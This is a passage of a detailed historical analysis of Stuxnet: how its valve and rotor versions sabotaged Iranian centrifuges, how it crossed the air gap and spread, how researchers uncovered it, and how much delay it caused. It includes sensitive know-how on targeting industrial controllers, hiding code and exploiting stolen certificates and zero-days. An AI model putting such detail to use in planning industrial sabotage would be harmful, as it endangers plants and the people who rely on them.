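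He gives several reasons for this restraint. If hundreds of centrifuges had failed at once, Iranian engineers would have found the cause fairly easily. Iran also had at least one spare centrifuge for every two it was running, so destroying many at once would not have delayed the program longer than destroying them gradually. He points out that Pakistan lost about 4,000 centrifuges to an earthquake in 1981 and still built a bomb. A steady run of unexplained failures could continue for years and would make Iran's engineers doubt their own competence.

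The other analysts describe a more violent attack, in which the rise to five times normal pressure could cause serious damage on its own. The Institute for Science and International Security estimates the normal pressure at an IR-1's rotor wall at 20 to 30 torr (a torr is 1/760 of an atmosphere) and says the gas turns solid at about 130 torr at 27°C. Five times normal is 100 to 150 torr, a range that includes that limit. Langner puts the limit at room temperature lower, at about 100 millibars (75 torr), which the attack would have passed before the cutoff. These comparisons assume that the pressure at the rotor wall rises in proportion to the pressure at the sensor, which nobody outside the operation has tested.

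The institute calculates that an attack could destroy up to 30 centrifuges per cascade, or 18%, if the machines in the feed stage survived, and all 54 open centrifuges if they didn't. It also suspects that the 110 isolated machines could be damaged, because the gas trapped inside them would keep circulating and heat up. Operators normally reopen the valves within a few minutes, so engineers have little experience of what happens after two hours.

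The estimate of 30 centrifuges per cascade is hard to reconcile with secrecy, because an attack on six cascades would break 180 machines. At the normal failure rate of up to 10% a year, the 984 centrifuges in those cascades would lose up to about 98 annually, so one attack could have caused nearly two years' worth of failures. Iran would surely have investigated. Either the designers expected far fewer breakages per attack, as Langner's account implies, or they were counting on Iran to blame almost any number of failures on its own poor workmanship.

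Iran's record doesn't settle the matter. The Institute for Science and International Security reports that up to 20% of the centrifuges crashed during the plant's first phase of operation, far more than Iran had expected and close to the institute's own calculation of 18%. For most of 2007, and again from late 2008 into 2009, the plant used more gas than it should have for the uranium it produced. Average output per centrifuge fell sharply in late 2008 and early 2009, although the number of machines in use hardly changed. Some of the excess gas may have gone into the dump tanks, where IAEA inspectors recorded several tonnes of enriched uranium.

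The valve version could explain all of this, but so could inexperienced staff running badly made machines, and the institute calls its conclusion preliminary. The best evidence that the attack disappointed its designers is that by the middle of 2009 they had built the rotor version, which changed the speed of the centrifuges instead. McDonald and colleagues infer that the valve version had not fully achieved its goals. Langner considers that possible, but thinks somebody may simply have wanted to try something new.

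### What the designers had to know

To build an attack this specific, the designers needed to know how many centrifuges were in each stage, how the plant's engineers labeled their valves, what pressures were normal and how the pressure controllers worked. Langner later reconstructed much of the layout from Iranian television and photographs of Ahmadinejad's 2008 tour. But the copy on VirusTotal dates from November 2007, before the tour, so the designers must have had other sources.

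The designers may still have had gaps in their knowledge. The code accepted three different systems for numbering the centrifuges, which suggests that the designers either were unsure which one the Iranian engineers used or expected the engineers to be inconsistent.

Some of what the attackers needed was probably not on any computer. Rebecca Slayton, a scholar at Cornell University, argues in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017) that engineers pass on much of their knowledge of an industrial plant by word of mouth. Her example is the methods and settings Iran used to control centrifuge pressure. Getting such knowledge takes human spies, who are expensive and may be caught.

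The designers also had to test the attack. Langner concludes that they must have had a working cascade of IR-1 centrifuges filled with real uranium hexafluoride, because changes in pressure or speed affect an empty machine differently. He infers this from the complexity of the code, but Sanger's reporting supports part of it. Sanger's sources told him that American laboratories ran destructive tests on centrifuges of the same basic design, which Libya had handed over when it gave up its nuclear program. Those tests would have shown how a centrifuge breaks, though not necessarily how a full cascade behaves.

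The valve attack was well tested, but it would not have worked after Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades. Langner adds that a small mistake or an unexpected change could also have crashed the controller's program, which would have led Iranian engineers to the malware. The malware rechecked the plant whenever engineers loaded a new program onto a controller, which offered some protection against attacking the wrong arrangement.

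### Crossing the air gap

Unlike fast16, the valve version could not spread from computer to computer by itself. It traveled only inside Step 7 project files, the folders in which engineers keep their control programs. If someone plugged a removable drive into an infected computer, the malware infected any project files on the drive. It then infected the next computer when an engineer opened one of those files. This kept it on the computers of people who worked with Siemens controllers and made discovery less likely. But somebody first had to get an infected file or laptop to the right engineers.

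Later changes to the code also had to be carried in, because the attackers could not reach the infected computers at Natanz directly from outside. A single drive could update all of them, since they could pass an update to one another over the local network. The attackers also could not call off the attack, because according to Langner the malware could not remove its code from an infected controller. The stop date in July 2009 ended the infection of new computers, but the attack could continue on controllers that already had the code.

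### The Dutch engineer

In 2019 the journalists Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported that the Dutch intelligence service had recruited an engineer to get into Natanz on behalf of the CIA and Israel's Mossad. Their unnamed intelligence sources described him as an Iranian who gathered information about the plant and later helped bring in the malware.

In January 2024 Modderkolk identified the man in the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant as Erik van Sabben, a Dutchman who lived in Dubai and worked for a transport company there. He had an Iranian wife and often traveled to Iran for work. He reportedly brought the malware into Natanz with a water pump he installed. The Dutch government reportedly did not know that its intelligence service was taking part in sabotage. Van Sabben died in a motorcycle accident in Dubai on January 16, 2009, aged 36.

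The two accounts differ on the man's nationality. The 2019 sources may have disguised his identity, or there may have been more than one agent. Neither account rests on documents that outsiders can examine, but they can use the malware to partly check what he could have delivered.

A pump is unlikely to have carried the malware into the plant. The valve version infected a computer only when somebody opened a project file in Step 7, and a pump doesn't run Step 7. Even if the pump had its own infected controller, Langner explains, the controller would contain only the payload and could not pass the malware back to a computer. It is technically possible, however, that installing a pump gave van Sabben a reason to be in the plant with a laptop or a USB stick, or to give a project file to the staff.

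The earliest known copy of the rotor version was compiled in June 2009, five months after van Sabben died. So if he brought a version of Stuxnet into Natanz, it was the valve version or one of several versions that, according to McDonald and colleagues, nobody has recovered.

Whether or not van Sabben was involved, the malware's design required someone with legitimate access. Langner believes that contractors were the usual route into Natanz, because guards let them bring in laptops and drives that were much less carefully protected than the plant's own computers. A contractor could have carried the malware in without knowing it.

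### What it cost

Slayton's *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) gives the fullest public estimate of what Stuxnet cost the attackers and Iran, though it covers the whole operation rather than the valve version alone. According to her summary in *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017), the attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran only tens of millions. Skilled labor, from hackers and system administrators to nuclear engineers, was the largest expense on both sides, and intelligence on the plant was especially expensive for the attackers.

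Slayton calls these retrospective order-of-magnitude estimates and says she made them partly to show how uncertain such figures are. Successful attackers rarely reveal their failed attempts, which also cost money. Press reports on van Sabben in 2024 gave a figure of about a billion dollars, which is consistent with hers to within an order of magnitude. But at least one other cost model gives the opposite result for Stuxnet, with defenders paying seven dollars for every dollar the attackers spent. The result depends heavily on which costs an analyst counts.

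In *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace* (2017), the political scientist Valeriano objects that Stuxnet is probably an outlier, since it combined an enormous attack with rather cheap protection for an isolated, hardened plant. Slayton replies that people study the Cuban missile crisis and Chernobyl because they were influential rather than typical. Her argument doesn't require Stuxnet to be typical, because she holds that the balance between attack and defense can be measured only for particular operations between particular opponents. But Valeriano's objection does count against using her figures to predict the cost of a different attack.

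The number of people who worked on Stuxnet is harder to estimate. Langner thinks a small group of specialists in industrial control systems could have written the valve attack, and that a much wider circle joined for the rotor version. McDonald and colleagues also see signs of different developers, because the two versions rely mainly on different software platforms. These observations leave out the spies, the testers and the centrifuge experts.

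Langner estimates that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack. He calls digital weapons "dirt cheap" compared with conventional ones, and an operation costing several hundred million dollars can still be cheaper than a war. Slayton estimates that both sides valued Iran's nuclear program at around $10 billion a year. Even a $500 million attack would have cost only 5% of one year's value, and she doubts that leaders on either side gave much thought to the price.

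## 2009 to 2010: the second version, its spread and its discovery

The second major version of Stuxnet changed the speed of the centrifuges at Natanz to break their rotors. Its developers compiled the first copy on June 22, 2009, and two more releases in March and April 2010. Unlike the valve version, it could spread from computer to computer by itself. It moved through Iranian engineering companies and then reached about 100,000 computers around the world. A small Belarusian antivirus firm found it in June 2010, and by the end of the year outsiders had worked out most of what it did.

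### How it recognized its target

The rotor version attacked the frequency converters that controlled the centrifuge motors. The February 2011 edition of Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* lists the conditions for an attack. The malware looked for one model of Siemens controller, connected through a particular communications module to at least 33 converters. The converters had to be made by Vacon of Finland or Fararo Paya of Tehran, and had to be running at between 807 and 1,210 hertz (cycles per second).

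These numbers fit Natanz well. The code supported up to six communications modules with 31 converters each, or 186 converters, enough for a cascade of 164 centrifuges with one converter per centrifuge. The middle of the frequency range is 1,008.5 hertz, and Iran often ran its machines at 1,007. That may be a coincidence, but it suggests the designers knew Iran was running the IR-1 below its nominal speed.

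The case that Stuxnet targeted Natanz is weakest on the frequency converters. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used either of the two brands that Stuxnet was written to attack, and officials close to the IAEA told them the agency didn't know which converters were there. If Natanz was the target, the attackers knew more about its converters than the inspectors did.

### Two attacks, weeks apart

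Once installed on a controller, the malware counted readings that showed the converters running in the expected range. It counted at most 60 a minute and waited for the total to reach 2,299,104. The counter started at 1,187,136, so the first wait lasted about

$$\frac{2{,}299{,}104 - 1{,}187{,}136}{60 \times 1{,}440} \approx 12.9 \text{ days}.$$

After another two hours, the first attack began. On Vacon converters, the malware raised the maximum frequency to 1,410 hertz and ordered the motors to run at full speed. Normal operation resumed after 15 minutes. The counter then restarted from zero, so the next wait was about 27 days.

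The second attack lasted 50 minutes. The malware ordered the motors down to 2 hertz, almost a standstill, and back up to 1,064 hertz. After another 27 days, the cycle began again with the first attack. In a full cycle of about 53 days, the centrifuges were under attack for 65 minutes, less than 0.1% of the time.

If one Windows computer served several infected controllers, the first to finish its wait triggered the others, so many cascades could change speed together.

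### What the speed did to a rotor

A spinning tube has to hold itself together against its own tendency to fly outward. For a thin wall, the stress in the metal is

$$\sigma = \rho v^2,$$

where $\rho$ is the density of the metal and $v$ is the speed of the wall. The wall speed is proportional to the frequency, so raising the frequency from 1,064 to 1,410 hertz multiplies the stress by $(1{,}410/1{,}064)^2 \approx 1.76$, an increase of 76%.

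Albright and colleagues put the mechanical limit of the IR-1's aluminum tubes at a wall speed of 440 to 450 meters per second. At the nominal speed of 334 meters per second, the stress on the metal is a little under 60% of what would break it. At 1,410 hertz, the wall moves at 443 meters per second, within the range where the rotor would probably fly apart.

However, the rotors may never have reached 1,410 hertz. The malware set the Vacon converters to speed up by 0.3525 hertz per second, so the rotors would have needed over 16 minutes to get there from the nominal speed and 19 minutes from Iran's usual speed, but the attack lasted only 15 minutes. The table uses the frequencies in Albright and colleagues' report and the formula above.

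| Frequency (Hz) | What it represents | Wall speed (m/s) | Stress compared with 1,064 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,007 | Speed at which Iran often ran the IR-1 | 316 | 10% lower |
| 1,064 | Nominal speed | 334 | – |
| 1,324 | Reached after 15 minutes from 1,007 | about 416 | 55% higher |
| 1,381 | Reached after 15 minutes from 1,064 | about 434 | 68% higher |
| 1,400 | Lower estimate of the rotor's limit | 440 | 73% higher |
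| 1,410 | Maximum set by the malware | 443 | 76% higher |

A rotor could still break at speeds below the limit. Albright and colleagues note that 1,324 or 1,381 hertz may lie beyond another of the rotor's natural frequencies, and that passing through that frequency could destroy the machine. An IR-1 with a badly made bellows would presumably fail sooner than the figures for sound metal imply.

Langner explains that the slowdown instead took the rotor through its natural frequencies twice, on the way down and on the way back up. A rotor might also lose its balance if it slowed with gas still inside. Langner says the machines nearly stopped, but Albright and colleagues think the frequency may have fallen by less than 200 hertz in the time available. In that case, a rotor would have passed through fewer of its natural frequencies, perhaps none.

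Both accounts suggest that the attackers wanted to raise the failure rate rather than destroy the plant at once. A second attack a month after the first makes sense only if the attackers expected many centrifuges to survive. The malware also did not interfere with the protection system, whose valves could still isolate broken centrifuges and release gas. Langner points out that the attackers already had code for interfering with that system, since the rotor version still contained the valve attack in disabled form.

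### What the operators could see

The rotor attack suspended the controller's normal program. Any display that got its data from the controller would have kept showing the last speed stored there, which looked right because centrifuges normally spin at a constant speed. The malware also switched off the converters' own warnings. Many accounts say that the rotor attack replayed recorded sensor readings, but according to Langner, only the valve attack did that.

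It hid its code as well. An engineer who used an infected computer to inspect the controller's program saw the original version.

But Langner considers this attack much easier to detect than its predecessor. Control engineers' diagnostic tools would have shown a suspended program. Infected monitoring computers queried the controllers every five seconds for data that only the malware had put there. Staff in the hall who took off their ear protection could also have heard 164 machines slow down and speed up again. The attack therefore depended on nobody at Natanz suspecting the controllers, much as fast16 had depended on engineers trusting their computers.

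### Why this version spread so widely

The valve version spread only through Siemens project files. The 2009 version could also spread through removable drives and local networks. It could copy itself across a network through shared folders, a flaw in how Windows handled printers, an older flaw that some users had not patched, and a Siemens database with a built-in password. In March 2010 the developers added an exploit for a flaw in how Windows handled shortcut files, which let the malware run as soon as somebody viewed the contents of an infected drive.

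Symantec counts four flaws for which Microsoft had no fix, two for spreading and two for gaining control of a computer once inside. A security magazine had already described the printer flaw in April 2009, and other malware had used the shortcut flaw in November 2008. From January 2010 the developers also signed one of Stuxnet's drivers with a digital certificate stolen from Realtek, a hardware maker, so Windows would treat the driver as legitimate.

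Langner explains all this by suggesting that the attackers had lost their direct route into the plant. Erik van Sabben's death five months before the first release fits this explanation, though no evidence links it to the redesign. Langner also suggests that other contractors may have installed the converters, and that the attackers may have hoped the malware would reach secret nuclear sites they didn't know about. The malware sent its operators the names and addresses of infected computers whenever it could connect to the internet, so even a stray infection might give them useful information.

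The developers set some limits on the malware's spread. By default, an infected drive stopped spreading it after three computers, and the code would stop infecting drives in June 2012. The malware never tried to infect random internet addresses. These limits were much looser than fast16's, which confined it to a single local network. The malware could still spread wherever people carried infected drives or companies linked their networks.

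### The five companies

Each time Stuxnet infected a computer, it added the machine's name, network and the time to a log inside itself, so every copy carried a record of the infections that led to it. By February 2011, Symantec had collected 3,280 samples, which recorded about 12,000 infections. All of them traced back to ten initial infections at five organizations with a presence in Iran.

Symantec withheld the names of the five organizations. Kaspersky, a Russian security firm, had collected more than 2,000 samples itself. Based on these, its paper *Stuxnet* (2014) identified four of the organizations with reasonable confidence and the fifth tentatively.

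| Organization | Business | First infected | Infected again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foolad Technic, Isfahan | Automation for steel and power plants | June 23, 2009 | April 26, 2010 |
| Behpajooh, Isfahan | Industrial automation | June 28, 2009 | March 23 and May 13, 2010 |
| Neda Industrial Group | Industrial control systems | July 7, 2009 | – |
| Control Gostar Jahed, Tehran | Industrial automation | July 7 or 19, 2009 | – |
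| Probably Kalaye Electric | Centrifuge development | May 11, 2010 (three computers) | – |

Kalaye Electric was identified mainly from a computer called KALASERVER and the company's central role in making the IR-1. Kaspersky also considered Kala Naft, another company under sanctions. The two dates for Control Gostar Jahed come from different readings of the logs. Kaspersky gives the earlier date, while Symantec's 26-day gap between compilation and infection fits the later one.

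The first infection came 12 hours after the developers compiled the code. Kaspersky argues that this almost rules out a USB stick, because there was so little time to deliver one. But somebody in Iran could have received the file over the internet and copied it to a USB stick. Symantec also warns that a wrongly set clock would distort such timings.

Zetter found a trace of the malware on a public forum, which she describes in *An Unprecedented Look at Stuxnet, the World's First Digital Weapon*, an extract from her 2014 book. On July 22, 2009, an engineer at Neda wrote to a Siemens user group that every computer at his company was showing the same error in a Step 7 file. He suspected a virus that spread through flash drives, because files copied by CD caused no trouble. Antivirus scans found nothing, and the discussion ended without a solution, 11 months before anyone identified Stuxnet.

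The March 2010 release accounts for 69% of the recorded infections. It started at Behpajooh and reached another network on April 24, which Kaspersky thinks belonged to Mobarakeh Steel, Iran's largest steelmaker. A company of that size exchanges files with dozens of others. Within two or three months, this branch of the infection had reached thousands of computers, and by July it had spread to companies in Russia and Belarus. The April release was almost identical but spread much less, so the size of the outbreak seems to have depended a lot on which company's network the worm happened to enter.

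### Whether it escaped from Natanz

*Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger 2012), the best-known account of the outbreak, instead reported that a programming error let Stuxnet escape from Natanz in the summer of 2010. According to the summary of that account in Time's *Obama, Israel Behind Stuxnet Worm and Accelerated Iran Cyberattacks*, the error, allegedly an Israeli one, let the malware infect an engineer's computer that was connected to the centrifuges, and it spread when he later went online. In an interview for WGBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012), Sanger recalled concluding that Stuxnet "had started in Natanz and escaped like a zoo animal", after first assuming that officials had released it outside the plant to get it in.

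His account relies on unnamed participants in the operation. They were in a position to know what officials told Obama, but probably few of them examined the code.

The main evidence against an escape comes from the logs. According to Virus Bulletin's *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets rather than escape from* (2014), Symantec's Liam O'Murchu concluded that every infection began outside Natanz. Langner also objects on technical grounds that neither an infected controller nor van Sabben's pump could pass the malware to an engineer's laptop.

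Neither argument is quite complete. The 12,000 recorded infections are a fraction of the total, so a branch that began at Natanz could be missing from the samples. Langner (2011) found Symantec's analysis plausible but could not check it without the data. Kaspersky later supported that analysis by reaching the same five starting points from its own collection. Langner's objection also leaves open the possibility that a laptop caught the malware from another Windows computer at Natanz and carried it out. That may well have happened, but it would have added to an outbreak already under way.

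The logs are much better evidence of where the malware started than officials' memories, and the theory that it escaped from the plant is probably wrong. Sanger's story may still be partly right. Kaspersky also blames "certain errors or design flaws" for the wider spread, and officials who had expected the malware to stay among a few contractors could fairly have called the outbreak a mistake. The story may have changed before it reached a reporter, so that an error that let the malware spread too widely was described as one that let it out of the plant.

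eWeek, citing the same reporting, says that Obama let the attacks continue and that two newer versions hit Natanz in the following weeks. The samples Symantec had gathered by February 2011 include nothing compiled after April 14, 2010. Either the later versions never left the plant, or Sanger's sources were thinking of the March and April releases and had the order of events wrong.

### How outsiders worked out what it was

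In June 2010, the Belarusian firm VirusBlokAda was investigating why some computers in Iran kept crashing and restarting. It found the malicious files and reported on June 17 that they spread through a previously unknown flaw in Windows shortcuts. This made the malware important to every antivirus company, but none of them yet knew what it was for.

Microsoft issued a warning about Stuxnet on July 16, 2010, and Verisign revoked the stolen Realtek certificate used to sign its drivers the same day. On July 17, the security firm ESET found a new driver signed with a second stolen certificate, from JMicron. On July 19, Siemens announced that it was investigating malware aimed at its monitoring software.

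Symantec contributed most to explaining how the malware worked. On August 6, it reported that Stuxnet could hide code on industrial controllers, which showed that the purpose was sabotage as well as spying. Symantec also produced the first figures on infections, by monitoring traffic to the command servers from July 20. By September 29, it had counted about 100,000 infected computers in over 155 countries, about 60% of them in Iran. The count missed machines that could not reach the servers, and data from Iran stopped on August 22, probably because Iran had blocked the connection, so the true total was higher and Iran's share may have been too.

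Langner, a control systems specialist, tested the malware on real controllers in his laboratory. In November he reported that the disabled attack on the valves fed prerecorded readings to the controller's own program, and Symantec confirmed this in February 2011. He complained that Symantec had not credited him. He and his colleagues wrongly assumed at first that the two attacks ran together, and later that the simpler one had come first.

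Nuclear analysts made the link to centrifuges. Symantec had found the frequencies in the code but did not know what they were for, and the February 2011 edition of its report still suggested a gas pipeline or power plant as the target. Albright and colleagues recognized 1,064 hertz because a government official had given them exactly that figure for the IR-1 centrifuge in mid-2008, long before Stuxnet became known. That match therefore didn't depend on interpretation after the event. In December 2010 they showed that 1,410 hertz also matched the rotor's breaking point, and two such matches are hard to explain by chance.

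Iran's part in the analysis is unclear. Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, said in November 2010 that Iranians had found the virus and stopped it before it did harm, but Ahmadinejad said days later that the virus had created problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges". A former member of Iran's computer emergency team told Langner that the team had done no testing and was following his publications.

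### Wide infection, little damage

About 40,000 of the infected computers Symantec counted were outside Iran, yet there is no documented case of Stuxnet breaking machinery anywhere except, presumably, at Natanz. Like the valve version, the rotor version interfered with a controller only if the equipment matched its target. The developers let it spread under loose conditions but made the conditions for sabotage very strict.

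Detailed knowledge of Natanz made the attack work and also protected other plants. An attacker who knew less would have had to let the code trigger under broader conditions, with more risk to everyone else.

The outbreak was also small by the standards of ordinary malware. ESET researchers wrote in SecurityWeek in 2010 that infections worldwide were tiny in number compared with those of Conficker, a common worm of the time, and had fallen steeply after an early peak. Kaspersky saw no visible damage to home and corporate computers. But the crashing machines in Iran and the errors at Neda were side effects of the worm, and thousands of companies had to clean their networks and check their controllers, at a total cost that nobody seems to have calculated.

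### What discovery cost the attackers

The attackers lost many of their tools within three months. Verisign revoked both certificates in July. Microsoft fixed the shortcut flaw on August 2 and the printer flaw on September 14, so neither could be used against computers with the updates installed. After Iran blocked the command servers in August, copies already inside the country could keep running on their own, but the attackers could no longer monitor or update them over the internet.

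The attackers could also no longer rely on the plant's staff being unaware of the sabotage, an advantage that would have been harder to replace than a software flaw. Iran now had a reason to suspect its controllers whenever centrifuges failed in groups. In mid-November 2010 it briefly stopped enrichment at Natanz, and Albright and colleagues wondered whether it was repairing damage or removing the malware. Symantec thought the attackers had probably finished their first attack by the time Stuxnet was discovered, so exposure may have hurt their future opportunities more than their past results.

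Langner speculates that the developers had stopped worrying about discovery and may have seen a benefit in showing what the United States could do. The rotor version's looser security gives this some support. But the malware hid its files on infected drives, and its developers used stolen certificates to avoid suspicion, which would have been wasted effort if they wanted attention. A simpler explanation is that they needed a new way into Natanz and accepted a higher risk of being caught.

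That decision also exposed the attackers' earlier work, because the rotor version still contained the valve attack, which helped researchers recognize the 2007 copy. Anyone with a sample could now study both attacks and the methods for getting them onto a controller. Other hackers later reused some of the Windows flaws.

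## 2010 to 2015: how much time the sabotage bought

Stuxnet probably broke about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz. In half a year, those machines would have done less than a tenth of the enrichment that one bomb requires by Holdren's estimate. Yet estimates of the delay vary widely. *Stuxnet: The World's First Cyber... Boomerang?*, an article in Inquiries Journal, repeats a claim by US officials that the attack set Iran back by eighteen months to two years. Slayton puts the setback at fewer than three months. Barzashka (2013) argues in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* that the attack may have benefited Iran on balance.

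The officials presumably had intelligence that they have never published. Everyone else relies mainly on the IAEA's quarterly counts of centrifuges and uranium, which few dispute. People disagree mostly about what Iran would have done if its centrifuges had kept working.

### What the inspectors counted

The IAEA never reported how many centrifuges broke. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (February 2010), it said that Iran had disconnected an unspecified number of centrifuges in 11 of the 18 cascades in unit A26, the second unit installed at Natanz. Those cascades held 1,804 centrifuges. Albright and colleagues inferred that about 1,000 had broken in late 2009 or early 2010 and that Iran had replaced them.

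About 5,900 centrifuges were spinning in November 2009. At a normal failure rate of 10% a year, around 150 of them would have broken within three months even without sabotage, which leaves roughly 850 other failures unexplained.

The table combines the IAEA's counts with the output figures that Albright and Walrond calculated. The centrifuge numbers are nominal totals for the cascades that Iran was feeding with gas, and some of those machines may have been idle.

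| Date | Cascades being fed | Centrifuges in them | Output per centrifuge in the preceding months (SWU a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 12, 2009 | 28 | 4,592 | 0.51–0.54 |
| November 2, 2009 | 24 | 3,936 | 0.55–0.64 |
| January 31, 2010 | 23 | 3,772 | 0.88–0.92 |
| May 24, 2010 | 24 | 3,936 | 0.90–0.92 |
| August 28, 2010 | 23 | 3,772 | 0.90–0.92 |
| November 5, 2010 | 29 | 4,816 | 0.78–0.99 |
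| February 20, 2011 | 31 | about 5,100–5,200 | 0.75–0.81 |

The timing mostly fits Stuxnet. Unit A26 had 12 cascades enriching uranium in June 2009, 10 in August and 6 in November, and the mass disconnection came after that. The first drop is a little early, because the rotor version dates from late June and would have had to reach Natanz and start attacking within weeks. It would have had plenty of time to cause the later losses. In November 2010 Salehi said that Westerners had sent the virus "one year and several months ago", which also points to mid-2009.

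Albright and colleagues considered it possible that Iran had built A26 out of bad parts, but found this odd, since the first unit, A24, ran fairly well and the second should have benefited from the experience. Bad parts also would not explain why the machines lasted so long before failing together. Stuxnet is the better explanation, although it is unclear why A24 showed no visible damage. Iran may have replaced broken machines there quickly, or A24 may have used frequency converters that the malware did not attack.

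At the end of 2010, the Langner Group expected the next inspection to show that the malware had damaged many more centrifuges than the 984 in six cascades. At that inspection, the IAEA found 53 cascades installed and 31 being fed, more than at any time since the losses. This doesn't quite refute the prediction, because the count leaves out damaged centrifuges that Iran had already replaced. But if the damage was still growing, Iran was replacing centrifuges at least as fast as it was losing them.

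### Output rose during the losses

The plant produced more enriched uranium while its centrifuges were failing. Between November 23, 2009 and January 29, 2010, it made 78 kilograms a month, 37% more than before, according to NPEC's *Iran Now on the Brink of Acquiring the Bomb*. That figure relies on Iran's own estimate, but IAEA inspectors verified in October 2010 that Iran had made 1,327 kilograms of enriched uranium hexafluoride since the previous November, or about 83 kilograms of uranium a month. An update on Iran's program from the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, gives the same monthly average for 2010, up from 56 kilograms in 2009.

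Iran also wasted less uranium gas. Up to November 2009 it had fed 11.7 kilograms into its centrifuges for every kilogram of enriched product, and over the next 11 months it needed 10.2.

Albright and Walrond suggest that the centrifuges that kept enriching had always been the better ones, most of them in A24. That would explain a higher average output per machine but not a higher total, because a plant doesn't produce more when its weakest machines stop. The remaining centrifuges must have improved, perhaps because Iran had replaced broken machines or an earlier problem had ended. If the valve version had been reducing output through 2009, its removal or failure would have raised output, but nobody outside Iran knows whether that happened.

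Rising output doesn't prove that Stuxnet had no effect, since output might have risen faster without the attack. The delay therefore can't be calculated from the production figures alone. Any estimate has to compare the plant's actual output with what it might have produced had it not been attacked.

### From broken machines to lost time

The simplest comparison assumes that Iran lost 1,000 centrifuges for six months and nothing else. At 0.8 to 0.9 SWU a year each, the loss is

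$$1{,}000 \times 0.5 \times (0.8 \text{ to } 0.9) = 400 \text{ to } 450 \text{ SWU}.$$

The loss was 8 to 9% of the 5,050 SWU that Holdren estimates one bomb requires, or 10 to 12% of the lower figure from Iran Watch. At its 2010 rate, the plant could have made it up in six or seven weeks.

To get a longer delay, one has to assume that Iran would have done more without the sabotage. The table below gives four versions of that assumption, all at 0.9 SWU per centrifuge a year. The last column converts each loss into months of delay by dividing it by the plant's actual output in 2010, about 280 SWU a month from 23 cascades.

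| What Iran would have run without the attack | Idle centrifuges | Lost work (SWU) | Share of Holdren's bomb | Months to make it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 more centrifuges for half a year | 1,000 | 450 | 9% | under 2 |
| The 30 cascades of June 2009, for a year | 1,148 | 1,030 | 20% | 4 |
| All of units A24 and A26, for a year | 2,132 | 1,920 | 38% | 7 |
| All 54 cascades planned for the three units, for a year | 5,084 | 4,580 | 91% | 16 |

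Slayton's figure of fewer than three months falls between the top two rows. Only the bottom row comes near the officials' claim, and it depends on the assumption that Iran was about to run every machine as well as its best ones. But the centrifuges in the third unit, A28, had not begun to spin when the trouble started. If the extra machines had managed only the 0.5 SWU typical in mid-2009, Iran would have needed nine months to make up the loss in that row.

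### Why Iran left so many centrifuges idle

Iran had 8,692 centrifuges installed in November 2009 and was enriching uranium with fewer than half of them. It had slightly fewer installed a year later, and only about 8,000 in late 2011. This two-year pause in growth is the best evidence for a long delay, because Iran had been adding an average of about 260 centrifuges a month since it opened the plant in February 2007.

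In February 2011, the Institute for Science and International Security concluded that Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge program in 2010 and "contributed to slowing its expansion", but had not delayed the buildup of low-enriched uranium, according to passages quoted in Iran Times. The institute also took the limited damage as a sign that destroying centrifuges by cyber attack may be harder than people think.

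The same report suggested that the losses were more serious than they looked, because Iran might have had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1s in total. Sanctions had made it hard to get maraging steel, which Iran needed for the bellows. Iran had already deployed 9,000 centrifuges and lost an estimated 1,000 in normal operation. Losing another 1,000 to Stuxnet would have been a loss of 7 to 8% of all the centrifuges it could ever build. But by August 2013 Iran had 19,505 centrifuges installed, according to Iran Times (2013). Even if that count includes some newer models, the shortage was either less severe than the institute believed or only temporary.

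Iran may have paused because it lacked steel or was waiting for better models, rather than because of the sabotage. It also had thousands of centrifuges standing idle, and little reason to install more until it could run those. It was not short of gas, since it had converted 371 tonnes of uranium into hexafluoride by 2010 and fed less than a tenth of that into the plant.

Analysts noticed the stagnation before they knew about the malware. *What is Iran's competence in operating centrifuges?* (Albright, Brannan and Stricker, July 2010) responds to a Financial Times article about the stagnation, which quoted Ivan Oelrich of the Federation of American Scientists as saying that the machines worked at only 20% efficiency. The paper puts the figure at least two to three times higher. The argument was about workmanship, which might have remained the accepted explanation if nobody had discovered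 Stuxnet.

When expansion resumed, Iran added more than 1,500 centrifuges a quarter, a faster pace than before. *The November 2012 IAEA Report on Iran and Its Implications* (Davenport, Kimball and Thielmann, 2012) shows that Iran added 991 at Natanz and 644 at its second plant, Fordow, in the autumn of 2012. At that pace, it could install in two months as many machines as Stuxnet had broken. Monthly output reached 155 kilograms in late 2013, almost three times the average for 2009.

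### Lost efficiency and lost trust

Sabotage can also delay enrichment if the surviving machines work less well. Output per centrifuge fell twice in these years. It first fell from 0.69 SWU in the autumn of 2008 to an average of about 0.55 over the following year, when the valve version may have been active. With about 4,500 machines running, that drop reduced Iran's output by some 600 SWU. The second decline came in 2011. Albright and Walrond calculate that Iran then used 5,860 centrifuges to produce what 4,820 would have produced a year earlier. The 1,040 extra machines represent about 900 SWU of lost output a year.

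Both losses are larger than the 450 SWU from the broken centrifuges, so it matters a lot whether Stuxnet caused them. Albright and Walrond think it may have shortened the lives of machines it did not break immediately. They also list ageing, poor manufacturing and the return to service of the weaker cascades in A26 as possible causes, and say the data are too general to decide between them. The average kept falling, to about 0.64 SWU in the winter of 2011–12 according to Acamedia's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, though that calculation used somewhat different assumptions. By then Iran had known about the malware for over a year, so ageing and poor manufacturing are more likely to be the main causes.

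If Stuxnet was nevertheless responsible for both declines and all the broken machines, the total loss would be about 2,000 SWU. That is less than half of Holdren's figure for one bomb and about seven months of the plant's work in 2010. Unless Stuxnet also slowed the plant's expansion, even this generous estimate falls well short of the officials' eighteen months.

There is less evidence that distrust of the equipment delayed Iran much. The clearest delay it may have caused is the brief shutdown of November 2010. The IAEA counted 29 cascades in use on November 5 and none on November 16, and Iran reported 28 in use by November 22. Even if the plant was shut down for all 17 days, it lost less than 200 SWU.

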